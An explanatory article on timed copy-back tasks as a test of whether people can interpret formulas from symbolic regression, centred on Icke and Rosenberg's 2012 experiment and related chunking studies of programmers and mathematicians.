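# Timed copy-back tasks as a test of whether people can interpret a symbolic model's formula

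## What a copy-back task is and what it is meant to measure

A copy-back task tests what a reader retains from a mathematical formula. The person sees the formula for a few seconds, then writes it down from memory. Often they also rate how hard the formula was to understand. Computer scientists have used the task to test whether people can interpret formulas that a program has learned from data. The most direct attempt is an experiment with 20 participants that Icke and Rosenberg reported in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012).

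### Formulas learned from data

A symbolic model is an explicit formula. It usually comes from symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it that fit a set of measurements. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary regression, in which the analyst chooses the form in advance (a straight line, say) and the computer fits only the numbers.

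Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, describes the usual method, genetic programming. The program starts from a population of random formulas, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and keeps the ones that fit well. After many generations, it returns one of the remaining formulas. Genetic programming is poor at tuning constants, so it can discard a formula with the right shape because one of its constants is off. Many programs therefore add a separate step to adjust the constants, as *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) explains.

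Aldeia points out that the resulting formula can make predictions and that a person can take it apart to study whatever produced the data. Physicists have recovered known laws from observations this way. In medicine, researchers have used electronic health records to learn a scoring equation that predicts treatment-resistant hypertension. A neural network may also predict very accurately, but scientists want to know why a system behaves as it does. Rowan and Doostan (2025) note in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* that scientists are used to compact expressions that stand for a small set of physical laws.

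None of this guarantees a formula that anyone can follow. The search tends to produce needlessly long formulas, so many programs penalise complexity, often by simply counting the formula's parts. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, consider that too simplistic. Rowan and Doostan complain that the field now equates having few terms with being interpretable. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, warn that even fairly small formulas can be hard for domain experts without a strong mathematical background, though they state this as a premise and give no data from readers. A copy-back task is one way to get such data.

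### Counting the parts of x/(y−1)

The standard way to measure and compare formulas is to draw each one as an expression tree. In the tree for x/(y−1), the division is at the top because it is the last operation carried out. Its left branch ends in x, and its right branch leads to a minus sign, which has two branches of its own, ending in y and 1.

The three operands, x, y and 1, are at the ends of the branches, and the two operators are division and subtraction. The size of the tree is the total number of nodes, 3 + 2 = 5. Its depth is the number of levels. Division is on the first level, x and subtraction are on the second, and y and 1 are on the third, so the depth is 3. A function such as a logarithm counts as an operator with a single branch, so log(x) has size 2 and depth 2.

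The tree has no parentheses because its shape shows which operands belong to each operator, but a reader needs them to write the formula down. Icke and Rosenberg used a linearised display, which puts the whole formula on one line with slashes and no stacked fractions. In this display, x/(y−1) takes seven characters, and someone who forgets the two parentheses writes x/y−1, a different formula. At x = 6 and y = 4, the original gives 2 and the miscopied version gives 0.5. Both formulas have three operands, two operators, size 5 and depth 3, so comparing these counts would not reveal the error.

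Two formulas can also compute the same function but differ in size and depth. The formula (x+x)/(y+y−2) has the same value as x/(y−1) for every input, but its tree has size 9 and depth 4. Aldeia lists equivalent and redundant expressions among the persistent problems of symbolic regression. Size, depth and copy-back scores therefore depend on how a function is written.

### One trial from start to finish

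In Icke and Rosenberg's version, the participant has already practised with a tablet pen and knows that each formula will stay on the screen for ten seconds. The formula x/(y−1) appears, and the participant studies it until the software removes it, then writes down whatever they remember. They then rate how easy the formula was to understand or interpret, on a continuous scale from 0 (very easy) through 0.5 (average) to 1 (very difficult). The software saves an image of the handwriting, and a researcher later marks it right or wrong.

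Icke and Rosenberg acknowledge that their pairing of rewriting and rating resembles a design that Awde, Bellik and Tadj used in 2008 to work out how best to present formulas to visually impaired users.

A trial yields three quantities:

- Accuracy is whether the written copy is correct or, for a formula, how many participants got it right. The 2012 experiment used exact-match scoring, which gives no partial credit, so x/(y−2) and a blank screen both count as failures.
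- Writing time is how long the participant takes to reproduce the formula. In the 2012 experiment the recorded time also covers the rating, so it mixes writing with making up one's mind.
- Perceived difficulty is the participant's own rating. It is the only point in the trial at which anyone asks about understanding.

Eighteen of the 20 participants copied x/(y−1) correctly. The median time was 19.6 seconds, and the median rating was 0.125, halfway between "very easy" and "easy".

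### Copying with the formula in view

In a transcription task, the formula stays visible while people copy it. In *Copying equations to assess mathematical competence*, Cheng (2014) had 20 adults copy equations from a card just above the writing tablet. In *Evaluating the Structure of Chunk Hierarchies in a Naturalistic Educational Task*, Cheng, Lui and colleagues analysed the pen strokes of American school students who copied formulas on iPads, with the formula always on the screen. The paper describes copying as a repeating cycle in which the copier looks at part of the formula, holds it in memory, writes it, and looks again.

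During transcription, people can look back at the original whenever they lose track, so a memory lapse causes a short delay, recorded as an extra look or a longer pause between pen strokes. In a copy-back task, everyone gets one look of the same length, so a lapse is much more likely to cause an error in the copy.

In *Measuring programming competence by assessing chunk structures in a code transcription task*, Albehaijan and Cheng (2019) asked 24 people to copy sections of Java code by hand. The number of times participants looked at the code per trial correlated strongly with independent measures of their competence in Java. A copy-back task omits this measure by design, which makes its error rate more informative.

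Researchers have also used the two tasks for different purposes. Cheng had everyone copy the same equations, and their pauses distinguished strong mathematicians from weak ones. Icke and Rosenberg had the same people copy all the formulas and used the scores to rank the formulas. Either task could serve either purpose, because a copying score depends on both the formula and the person copying it. Attributing the result to just one of them therefore requires a further argument.

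### What the reader has to hold in mind

Once the formula disappears, the participant depends on working memory, the limited store that holds information for seconds while a person uses it. Someone reading x/(y−1), for instance, has to remember "x divided by" while processing the part in parentheses. Without rehearsal, the contents of working memory last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Writing out a formula can take much of that time, so a participant probably has to keep repeating the end of a long one while writing the beginning.

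Psychologists measure the capacity of this store in chunks. A chunk is a group of symbols that a person remembers as one unit because the group is familiar or meaningful. Cheng and colleagues give the example of =a²+4ab, which a beginner in algebra might hold as four chunks (=, a², +4 and ab) and an expert as one. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised it to about four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows that researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit. The exact number matters less for copy-back than the unit, because a store with room for four chunks could not hold seven separate characters but could easily hold "x over" and "y minus one".

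People form chunks in two ways, which *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) says researchers conflate. Deliberate chunking is a conscious strategy, such as turning x/(y−1) into the phrase "x over one less than y". Automatic chunking happens unintentionally, through long familiarity. A person who has used the quadratic formula for years sees √(b²−4ac) as a single thing. A correct copy could come from either kind of chunking, or from neither, since a person can also repeat the symbols mechanically for a few seconds.

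### What "interpretable" might mean for a formula

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and two of the terms he set out recur in work on formulas.

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output for given inputs. Lipton took this to mean going through every calculation in a reasonable time. For example, a reader who works out that x/(y−1) equals 2 when x = 6 and y = 4 has simulated the formula. The term is still used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by simulatability, and describes symbolic regression as aiming for it by searching for short expressions that a person can inspect directly.

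Decomposability is how well a person can explain what a model's parts do and how the model behaves. Lipton asked that every input, constant and calculation have an intuitive explanation, which he noted rules out models with anonymous inputs. The formulas in the 2012 experiment would fail this requirement, since Icke and Rosenberg used bare letters to keep subject knowledge from affecting the results. Virgolin and colleagues found a version that works for bare letters. They asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, such as whether the output can be negative or is always defined. A reader decomposes x/(y−1) in this sense by noticing that it has no value at y = 1 and is negative when x is positive and y is below 1.

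A copy-back trial requires neither of these things, which raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) stresses that measuring something is more than correlating with it, and that on the modern view validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. For example, the result for x/(y−1) shows almost directly that 18 of 20 people could write the formula from memory, but it takes an argument to conclude that they could interpret it.

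### Why copying might indicate understanding, and why it might not

Reproducing a formula is not the same act as understanding it, so why should one indicate the other?

Exact-match scoring can pass a participant who doesn't understand a formula and fail one who understands how it behaves. Suppose the formula is x/(y−1). One participant might repeat the symbols under her breath and write them out perfectly, with no idea what happens as y approaches 1. Another might see straight away that, for positive x, the output rises sharply as y falls towards some small number, but then write x/(y−2).

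Imaginary cases like these do not sink the task, since a test can be useful and still misjudge some people. If readers who understand a formula usually remember it better, the average over 20 of them might still put formulas in a sensible order. Whether it does, and whether some other test would do better, is where opinions divide. There are four main views:

- Reproduction shows understanding, because a reader who has grasped how a formula fits together can rebuild it from a few meaningful pieces, while one who has not must remember it symbol by symbol.
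- Reproduction shows the reader's memory and skill, which is how Cheng uses copying and also how Riga and Kouroupetroglou (2024) approached it when they measured how well 16 blind people could retain mathematical expressions.
- Researchers should test people on using the formula, as Virgolin and colleagues did when they asked 334 respondents about the outputs and behaviour of formulas.
- Researchers should ask people to judge the formula, because readers can differ over which form is easier or more useful even when nearly all of them understand it, as happened in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), where 92 to 100% of answers to a comprehension question were correct for every form on offer.

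## The 2012 experiment that tested formulas by copy-back

Icke and Rosenberg wanted to build people's judgements of formulas into a search program. The program takes a table with many columns, such as chemical measurements of wines, and searches for a two-dimensional scatterplot in which the different kinds of wine form separate groups. Each axis is a formula that combines some of the original columns. If the formula for the horizontal axis is x/(y−1), a reader can say roughly what it means for a wine to lie far to the right. A plot may still separate the wines if that formula has 40 symbols, but few people could say why.

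*Multi-Objective Genetic Programming Projection Pursuit for Exploratory Data Modeling* (2010) describes a version of the program that searches for plots that score well on both separation and interpretability. Users can plug in any measure of interpretability, so the choice matters a lot. The experiment tested whether readers' opinions of interpretability follow the usual measure, expression tree size, or something else.

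The paper was published in 2012, but Icke (2011) had already described the same experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Data Visualization and Classification*. Icke and Rosenberg (2011) also reported their user study in a two-page conference paper, *Automated measures for interpretable dimensionality reduction for visual classification*. The dissertation explicitly links copying to understanding by treating "readability of the expressions as an indicator of interpretability", but the experiment does not check that indicator against a second test, such as asking participants to work out a value.

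### Twenty people, thirty formulas

All 20 participants had a graduate degree or were studying for one. They also judged scatterplots for the other half of the study. Software ran the formula sessions without intervention from an experimenter.

The researchers wrote 30 formulas using five letters (t, u, x, y and z), numbers, the four arithmetic operations, logarithms, square roots, exponentials and powers. Tree sizes ranged from 2 to 19. They tested each formula the same way as x/(y−1), in a ten-second trial.

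The first five formulas were for calibration, though participants weren't told this. They started with x² and ended with a 19-node mixture of roots, logarithms and exponentials, so that people saw the whole range before rating the rest. Otherwise, someone might rate the first middling formula "very difficult" and have no higher rating left for a harder one. The analysis excludes these five. Each participant saw the remaining 25 in a random order so that tiredness or practice wouldn't always affect the same formulas.

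### What the participants copied, and how they rated it

The table gives six of the 25 scored formulas. A dot means multiplication, and the time covers both writing and rating. The last formula, shortened in the table, is a sum of five letters, each multiplied by a decimal: t by 0.1, u by 0.5, z by 0.2, y by 0.4 and x by 0.3.

| Formula | Size | Median rating | Median time (seconds) | Correct copies (of 20) |
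|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/(y−1) | 5 | 0.125 | 19.60 | 18 |
| 0.2·t+u·y | 7 | 0.25 | 23.48 | 20 |
| log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x) | 11 | 0.375 | 15.39 | 12 |
| ((t·x)/u)−((y−z)/x) | 11 | 0.625 | 17.44 | 2 |
| (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z) | 19 | 0.637 | 19.63 | 2 |
| 0.1·t+0.5·u+…+0.3·x | 19 | 0.75 | 22.16 | 1 |

Icke expected people to rate a formula as difficult if they often failed to reproduce it, and they did. Across the 25 formulas, the correlation between rated difficulty and failed copies was 0.94, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line. Icke reads this as a sign that people's ratings were consistent with their behaviour.

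That correlation compares formulas, using each one's median rating and total number of correct copies. We can't infer from it whether a person who miscopied a formula rated it as harder than the people who copied it correctly. Participants also rated each formula straight after trying to write it down, so someone who had just got stuck halfway through might well have called it difficult for that reason.

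Time was much less informative. Icke found no meaningful relationship between the time people took and the rating they gave. The median time was 18.69 seconds for log(x), which everyone copied correctly, and 19.27 seconds for a 17-node formula that nobody copied correctly. Icke's explanation is that people probably didn't spend long on formulas they found hard, which seems plausible, since someone who can only remember the first half of a formula has less to write.

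Third, participants gave every formula with up to seven nodes a median difficulty rating of 0.3 or less, on a scale where 0.25 means "easy". At least 16 of the 20 people copied each of these nine formulas correctly. At eight nodes, the rating rose to 0.475 and the number of correct copies fell to 13.

Only one scored formula had size 7 and only one had size 8, so the results don't establish seven nodes as a limit. The size-7 formula is 0.2·t+u·y, the sum of two small products. The size-8 formula is e raised to the power (t+u), multiplied by (z−1). It has one more node, but it also has an exponential and two groups in parentheses. Either the extra node or the added structure could account for the jump. The data support the looser claim that graduates find very small formulas easy and start to have trouble somewhere around eight or nine nodes.

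### The equation for perceived difficulty

Size alone predicts the ratings fairly well. In Icke's analysis, it accounts for 79% of the variation in the median ratings, the number of operators for 80%, and depth for 65%. But size cannot explain why people rated formulas of the same size differently. For example, of the two 11-node formulas in the table, the sum of logarithms had a rating of 0.375 and 12 correct copies, while the difference of two fractions had a rating of 0.625 and only two correct copies.

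Icke therefore also counted blocks, which are recognisable components of a formula, such as the products in a long sum. Icke gives x/(y−1) two blocks with an average size of 2, which fits if x is one block (one node) and y−1 is the other (three nodes). The sum of five products has five blocks of three nodes each.

Icke then used linear regression, which finds the weights that make a sum of the chosen counts match the ratings as closely as possible. The result was:

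Predicted rating = 0.0854 × depth − 0.2568 × blocks − 0.1014 × average block size + 0.0899 × size + 0.2151

Take the last formula in the table, the sum with five decimals. Its depth is listed as 5, and it has 5 blocks with an average size of 3 and a total size of 19. The equation gives

0.427 − 1.284 − 0.304 + 1.708 + 0.215 ≈ 0.76,

and the participants' median rating was 0.75, so the prediction is almost exact.

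The formula (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z) has the same four counts, so the prediction is again 0.76, but the participants' rating was 0.637. The equation can't separate the two formulas because it contains nothing about what the symbols are. People may have found this formula easier because it has only five letters that each appear twice, whereas the previous one has five different decimals to remember, each attached to its own letter. But hardly anyone could copy either formula, and a gap of 0.11 between two medians from 20 people could also be chance.

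The equation's largest error among the 25 formulas is for (z/x)+((x/y)/(t/u)), where it predicts 0.47 and people said 0.625. The formula contains four divisions, all written with slashes on a single line, and the equation treats a division exactly like an addition.

Depth also depends on how the additions are grouped. The listed value of 5 for the long sums is correct if the tree is balanced, with two products on one side and three on the other. If the additions run strictly from left to right, the tree has six levels and the prediction rises to 0.85, even though the participant would see the same thing on screen.

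Icke concludes that people find long and nested formulas harder, and that a small number of compact blocks makes a formula easier. The first conclusion follows from the equation, but the second doesn't, at least not directly, because both block terms have negative weights. At a fixed size and depth, the predicted difficulty falls as blocks become more numerous or larger.

Nobody can change these counts one at a time. Adding a sixth product to the long sum adds one block, which lowers the predicted difficulty by 0.26, but it also adds four nodes, which raise it by 0.36. If the depth stays at 5, the predicted difficulty rises by about 0.10. The weights therefore make sense only when taken together, and the −0.2568 is not the benefit of adding a block.

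### What 25 formulas can support

An equation with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of ratings yet fail to predict the rating of a new formula. This one has five adjustable numbers, fitted to 25 formulas. Leave-one-out fitting is a standard way to check for this problem. The analyst removes one formula, fits the equation to the other 24, compares its prediction for the missing formula with the rating people gave, and repeats this for every formula.

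Icke describes the model as trained with leave-one-out cross-validation and reports a correlation of 0.9598 between predicted and actual ratings. But applying the printed equation to all 25 formulas gives the same correlation, so the published figure appears to measure how well the equation fits the formulas used to set its weights. Running leave-one-out cross-validation on the published table gives a lower correlation, about 0.93.

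That is still high, which supports the conclusion that, within this set of formulas, the link between structure and rated difficulty doesn't depend on any single formula. If Icke and Rosenberg had written a 26th formula in the same style and shown it to the same people, the equation would probably have predicted its rated difficulty closely.

The equation would do less well on a formula of an unfamiliar shape. One of the 25, e raised to the square root of the logarithm of t², has one variable, four operators and no branches, and no other formula in the set looks like it. People gave it 0.25, and 19 of the 20 copied it correctly. The equation predicts 0.33 for it when fitted to all 25 formulas, but 0.45 when fitted without it. Leaving out one formula at a time is also an easier test than it looks, because 11 of the 25 have the same four counts as at least one other formula, which stays in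 the fit.

Leave-one-out fitting also doesn't test how well the equation works for other readers, because it leaves out formulas, not people. All 25 ratings come from the same 20 graduates, and school pupils or working physicists might use the scale quite differently. The equation can also predict difficulties beyond the end of the scale for larger formulas. For a formula with 30 nodes, eight levels and four blocks averaging six nodes each, it predicts a difficulty of 1.96 on a scale that stops at 1. Symbolic regression programs can easily produce formulas of that size.

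Finally, the equation predicts ratings and does not use the number of correct copies. The experiment's main product is therefore a model of people's opinions about formulas, given just after they had tried to copy them. Icke presented only the results based on ratings after finding the times uninformative, and this looked harmless because ratings correlated strongly with failures.

### The precursor by Awde, Bellik and Tadj

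The idea of having people rewrite formulas and rate them came from research on blind readers. In *Complexity of mathematical expressions in adaptive multimodal multimedia system*, Awde, Bellik and Tadj (2008) wanted a computer to choose how to present a formula to someone who cannot see it. Speech or ordinary Braille may be enough for a simple formula, while a complicated one may need a tactile printout that keeps its two-dimensional layout. The computer needs a complexity score to choose automatically.

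Awdé (2009) reprints the study with its full results in *Techniques d'interaction multimodales pour l'accès aux mathématiques par des personnes non-voyantes*. The 50 participants were university graduates in subjects from mathematics to literature. They worked through 72 formulas, ten from each of six branches of mathematics and then a mixed set of 12. They read the formulas on a screen, so the study measured complexity for sighted readers and left tests with blind users for later work.

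Unlike in the 2012 experiment, participants could look at a formula for as long as they liked. When they thought they knew it, they hid it, wrote it on paper and rated its complexity from 1 (very simple) to 5 (very complex). The researchers recorded reading time and writing time separately.

They also gave partial credit, using an error rate taken from speech recognition. The rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the participant's version from the original, divided by the number of operators and operands in the original. Someone who writes x/(y−2) instead of x/(y−1) has made one substitution among five parts, an error rate of 20%, whereas exact-match scoring would mark the whole answer wrong.

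Two arithmetic formulas in the experiment each had five operands and four operators, but one was nested a level deeper and contained several sets of brackets. On average, people studied the shallower formula for 13.06 seconds and the deeper one for 24.87 seconds. The error rate rose from 1.48% to 8.15%, and the average rating from 2.67 to 4.33. Because both formulas had the same number of operands and operators, this is good evidence that structure itself matters, though it comes from only one pair.

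Familiarity also mattered. One formula in the analysis set took longer to memorise than another with more parts, which Awdé attributes to participants who did not know the logarithm. In trigonometry, participants with a scientific background found two formulas equally complex, while others found one of them harder. Some people needed a summary of logical notation before they could attempt the logic formulas, which still took longer to read than arithmetic formulas with similar counts. Icke and Rosenberg's 25 formulas mix familiar and less familiar functions, but their equation has no term for familiarity.

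Awde and his co-authors also produced an equation: complexity = 0.39 × operands + 0.10 × operators + 0.16 × depth. They counted depth as the number of connections from the top of the tree to the farthest end, so x/(y−1) has a depth of 2. Its predicted complexity is 1.17 + 0.20 + 0.32 = 1.69, within their "simple" band. Participants gave formulas with the same counts an average of 1.58.

To get the weights, they grouped formulas with identical counts and kept the 13 groups that had at least two members. The equation then put 11 of the 13 groups and 59 of the 72 individual formulas in the right one of five categories. By their figures, 38 of the 72 formulas had a combination of counts that no other formula shared, so they were not used in the fitting, which makes the result for individual formulas a fairer test than it first appears. But the categories are wide. A group with an average rating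 of 3.83 and a prediction of 4.30 is scored as a success because both numbers fall in the "complex" category. A group with a rating of 2.26 and a prediction of 2.60 is scored as a failure, despite its smaller error, because a category boundary falls between the two numbers.

The older equation gives the long sum of five products a score of about 5.4, above the top of its own five-point scale, but people in 2012 put that formula between "average" and "difficult". The formula is long, but it repeats the same small pattern five times. Counting blocks let Icke account for this repetition, which the older equation misses because it uses only operands, operators and depth.

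The two studies' findings on time seem to conflict. Awdé found that reading time, writing time and rated complexity rose together, whereas Icke and Rosenberg found no useful link between time and rating. The designs may explain much of the difference. In the earlier study, people decided how long to study each formula and spent longer on hard ones. Icke and Rosenberg fixed that period at ten seconds, so they could only time what came afterwards. Participants in the earlier study also treated a formula that took a long time to memorise as very complex, so their ratings depended partly on time.

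### No known replication

No replication of the 2012 experiment appears to have been published. It would be easy to organise a second group of people to copy and rate the same 25 formulas. This would test whether the ratings hold for people other than the original 20, which leave-one-out fitting cannot do.

Icke used the result to build a measure called structural complexity, based on tree size, depth and blocks, to guide the search program. Outside that project, the later studies closest to the experiment used different tasks. Riga and Kouroupetroglou tested how well blind people retained formulas they heard, touched, or both, so they were studying how the medium affects memory.

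Virgolin and colleagues had nearly the same aim as Icke: to use people's responses to learn an equation that could steer a search towards interpretable formulas. But they used multiple-choice questions instead of copying, and drew on 1,000 computer-generated formulas instead of 25 hand-made ones. Each respondent answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

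## The case that reproducing a formula shows understanding

Icke treated a correct copy as a sign that a formula is interpretable, but had no separate evidence for the link. The main argument for the link rests on the limits of working memory. If a reader can hold only about four chunks, anyone who reproduces a formula of 20 or 30 characters must have grouped the characters. The most useful groups follow the formula's structure, and seeing that structure is a large part of understanding the formula.

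One formula in the 2012 experiment was a sum of five products, (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z). Its 29 characters are far too many to remember one by one. A reader who sees it as "five products added together" still has to remember five pairs of letters, one more than Cowan's limit of four chunks. That would help explain why hardly anyone copied it correctly.

The argument works best for formulas of medium length. People can reproduce a very short formula by rote, and even people who understand a formula will fail to reproduce it if it is long enough.

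### Recall as a test of understanding programs

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made this argument about computer programs in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior* (1976), which reviewed ways to test whether someone understands a program. He thought multiple-choice questions were often unrealistic, and he called people's ratings of their own understanding "dubious but easy to capture". (Icke's equation for perceived difficulty rests on similar ratings.) He proposed memorisation as another measure. He argued that people memorise complex material by absorbing meaningful chunks, so they have to comprehend it first, and therefore "success at recall is a measure of comprehension".

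To test this, he gave 79 people two listings in FORTRAN, a programming language for scientific calculation. One was a working program of 20 lines, and the other was 17 lines from a different program, in random order. People had three minutes to study each listing and four minutes to write it down. A line counted only if it was identical to the original and in roughly the right place.

| Experience | People | Correct lines, working program (of 20) | Correct lines, shuffled program (of 17) |
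|---|---|---|---|
| No FORTRAN | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| End of first course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking further courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The most experienced group recalled about ten more lines of the working program than the beginners did, but only about two more lines of the shuffled one. Shneiderman's explanation is that an experienced programmer reads the first four lines of the working program as "set four variables to zero" and a later group of lines as a loop that keeps totals, while a beginner has to remember each line, or even each symbol, separately.

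Errors can also be evidence of understanding. *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) reports that advanced participants often wrote a program that did the same job as the original but differed in detail. For instance, they changed the order of statements or renamed a variable throughout. People who had memorised the text by rote would be unlikely to make such mistakes. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that experts remember what a program does and then write it out afresh.

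Someone who sees x/(y−1) and writes x/(−1+y) has reordered the denominator without changing the formula's meaning. Such answers are probably the best evidence that recall can reflect understanding, but a strict scoring rule discards them.

### Does recall go with other signs of understanding?

Shneiderman and Mayer also compared recall with the ability to modify a program. They gave a 26-line program to two groups of 30 students. One group's version began with a five-line comment explaining the program's purpose, while the other's had many small comments that restated what individual lines did. The students made three changes to the program, studied it for another five minutes and then wrote down as much of it as they could from memory. The group with the explanatory comment did better at both tasks.

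Shneiderman and Mayer took this as support for using recall to measure comprehension, though they wrote that the hypothesis still needed validating. The support is fairly weak. One difference in comments shifted a group's average recall and the average quality of its changes in the same direction, but that doesn't show that the students who remembered most also made the best changes. The students had also worked on the program before recalling it, whereas a participant in a copy-back task has only looked at the formula.

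The abstract of Shneiderman (1977), *Measuring computer program quality and comprehension*, offers recall as a "further basis" for judging comprehension, alongside other tests. It argues that debugging, modifying a program and answering questions about it all have weaknesses too. Di Persio, Isbister and Shneiderman (1980), *An experiment using memorization/reconstruction as a measure of programmer ability*, used the task to assess programmers instead of programs.

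Rugaber and Tisdale, in *Software Psychology Requirements for Software Maintenance Activities*, describe Shneiderman's three levels of program understanding: what each line does, how the lines work together, and what the whole program is for. They say successful reconstruction from memory indicates all three, but also report that a person can have one level without the others.

### Why the scrambled version matters

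The shuffled listing tests several simpler explanations for Shneiderman's first result. Graduate students and faculty might have better memories, write faster or know how to spell FORTRAN's keywords, but all of these would help them with shuffled lines too. Those lines no longer form a program, so if the experts' lead shrinks there, their advantage must depend largely on how the lines fit together.

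Critics pointed out that the two listings came from different programs and had different lengths. Shneiderman therefore ran a second version with a single 74-line program, which half the participants saw in its proper order and the rest saw shuffled. The 16 nonprogrammers averaged 13.1 correct lines when the program was in order and 10.1 when it was shuffled. The 16 experienced students averaged 24.8 and 18.9.

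Shneiderman counted this as support because the difference was statistically significant only for the experienced students, though he admitted hoping for stronger results. But the chunking argument depends on experienced students benefiting more from the proper order than nonprogrammers, and he reports no test of that. The experienced students gained 5.9 lines and the nonprogrammers 3.0, but the proportional gains were nearly identical, at 31% and 30%. People also apparently scored points by writing out the program's many repetitive statements.

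McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) provided better evidence in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*. They showed 53 people a 31-line ALGOL W program, again either in its normal order or scrambled. Participants studied it for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered, repeating this five times. The more skilled groups recalled clearly more than the less skilled ones when the program was in its normal order, but not when it was scrambled.

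The difference arose on particular lines. Nearly everyone remembered the opening line, which is just the word BEGIN. But of those who saw the normal version, all three experts and 11 of the 12 intermediates remembered a line that starts the inner part of a loop for reading in a table of numbers, while only two of the 12 beginners did. Programmers write loops like this constantly, so it makes sense that they would remember one as a unit. Still, only three experts saw each version, which is a very small sample.

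In a more recent master's thesis at Leiden University, *What's in a chunk?*, de Groot adapted the experiment for the programming language Java and ran it online. She had less success, finding only marginally significant effects of expertise or scrambling. She notes that people typing code against the clock make many typos, which may have obscured a real difference.

### Mathematicians and Pascal's triangle

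Programs are much longer than most formulas, so the same pattern may not hold in mathematics. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 mathematicians, from master's students to professors, with 109 people of similar age and education from subjects such as law and history. Each person saw six kinds of material for 20 seconds, in both a structured and an unstructured version, and then reproduced it. The table gives the average number of units each group reproduced correctly.

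| Material (maximum score) | Mathematicians, structured | Others, structured | Mathematicians, unstructured | Others, unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of Pascal's triangle (24) | 17.07 | 13.10 | 7.67 | 7.11 |
| Number series (15) | 5.56 | 3.91 | 2.84 | 2.57 |
| Multiplication table modulo 7 (36) | 24.72 | 18.95 | 9.58 | 8.71 |
| Theorem and proof (36) | 12.76 | 8.80 | 8.34 | 6.93 |
| Graphs (15) | 11.05 | 7.71 | 8.26 | 5.28 |
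| Triangles (9) | 8.67 | 8.51 | 6.09 | 5.09 |

The three sets of numbers fit the chunking argument very well, because the mathematicians had a clear lead when the numbers followed a pattern and no reliable lead when they didn't. With the theorem, they were ahead on both versions but by more on the structured one. The graphs don't fit, since the mathematicians' lead was about the same on both versions. The structured triangles were so easy that almost everyone got full marks, so they couldn't show a difference between the groups.

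Some of this material can be worked out instead of remembered, unlike most formulas. Each number inside Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so a person who recognises the triangle can calculate the numbers. A reader can't do that with the 2012 formula 0.1·t+0.5·u+…+0.3·x, because no rule pairs t with 0.1 or u with 0.5. A reader who sees that it is a weighted sum knows its form but still has to memorise five decimals.

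A researcher can also mistake recognition of a formula for understanding. Feitelson, in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, warns that using textbook examples may test how well people know the textbook. A copy-back task that included the quadratic formula would have the same problem. Many people could write it from memory after seeing the first few symbols, including some who don't know why it works.

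### How readers group algebra

A 1983 experiment by Bernard, described in *The role of structural context in perception* (Ranney, 1987), is the closest thing to a copy-back task with a scrambled control. People saw either an equation or a meaningless string of algebraic characters for 1.5 seconds and then reported what they had seen. They recalled the equations much more accurately. Ranney thinks this is probably because people could group the symbols of an equation in memory, as the chunking argument would predict.

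Two experiments by Jansen, Marriott and Yelland at Monash University show more precisely what the groups are. In the first, *Perceiving Structure in Mathematical Expressions* (1999), 24 people experienced with algebra saw an equation of 12 to 14 characters for 2.5 seconds. After a one-second blank, they saw a fragment and had to decide whether it came from the equation. If the equation contained x(2y−5), a well-formed fragment would be (2y−5) and an ill-formed one would be x(2. Both fragments appear in the equation, so a person who had stored it as a plain string of characters should recognise them equally well.

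People took 1,147 milliseconds to recognise well-formed fragments and got 13.1% of them wrong, compared with 1,352 milliseconds and 23.5% for ill-formed ones. These figures exclude another 13 people, more than a third of everyone tested, who had made too many errors.

A well-formed fragment might look more familiar, wherever it came from. Jansen, Marriott and Yelland (2000), in *Constituent Structure in Mathematical Expressions*, dealt with this by using only fragments that make sense on their own. For example, u·y and t+u are both valid algebra and both appear in 0.2·t+u·y, but only u·y is a branch of the expression tree. The formula multiplies t by 0.2 and u by y before adding, so it never adds t to u. The 24 experienced participants recognised fragments like u·y 196 milliseconds faster than fragments like t+u, and made fewer errors (14.8% against 25.2%). This is good evidence that people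 store an equation in pieces that match its tree.

Jansen and colleagues then repeated both tests with 18 Australian pupils aged 12 and 13, who had met the idea of a variable but had not yet learned the notation for powers. They expected these pupils to show no preference, but the pupils got 36.1% of well-formed fragments wrong and 51.7% of ill-formed ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The error rate was 34.1% for fragments that matched the tree and 53.6% for those that did not.

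This is a problem for the view that reproduction shows understanding. The pupils made many more errors than the adults, so knowledge of algebra clearly helps. But they seem to have grouped the symbols correctly in equations they could hardly have explained. Perhaps brackets and fraction bars were enough to show them which symbols belonged together. If so, a person can divide a formula into the right chunks without knowing what it does.

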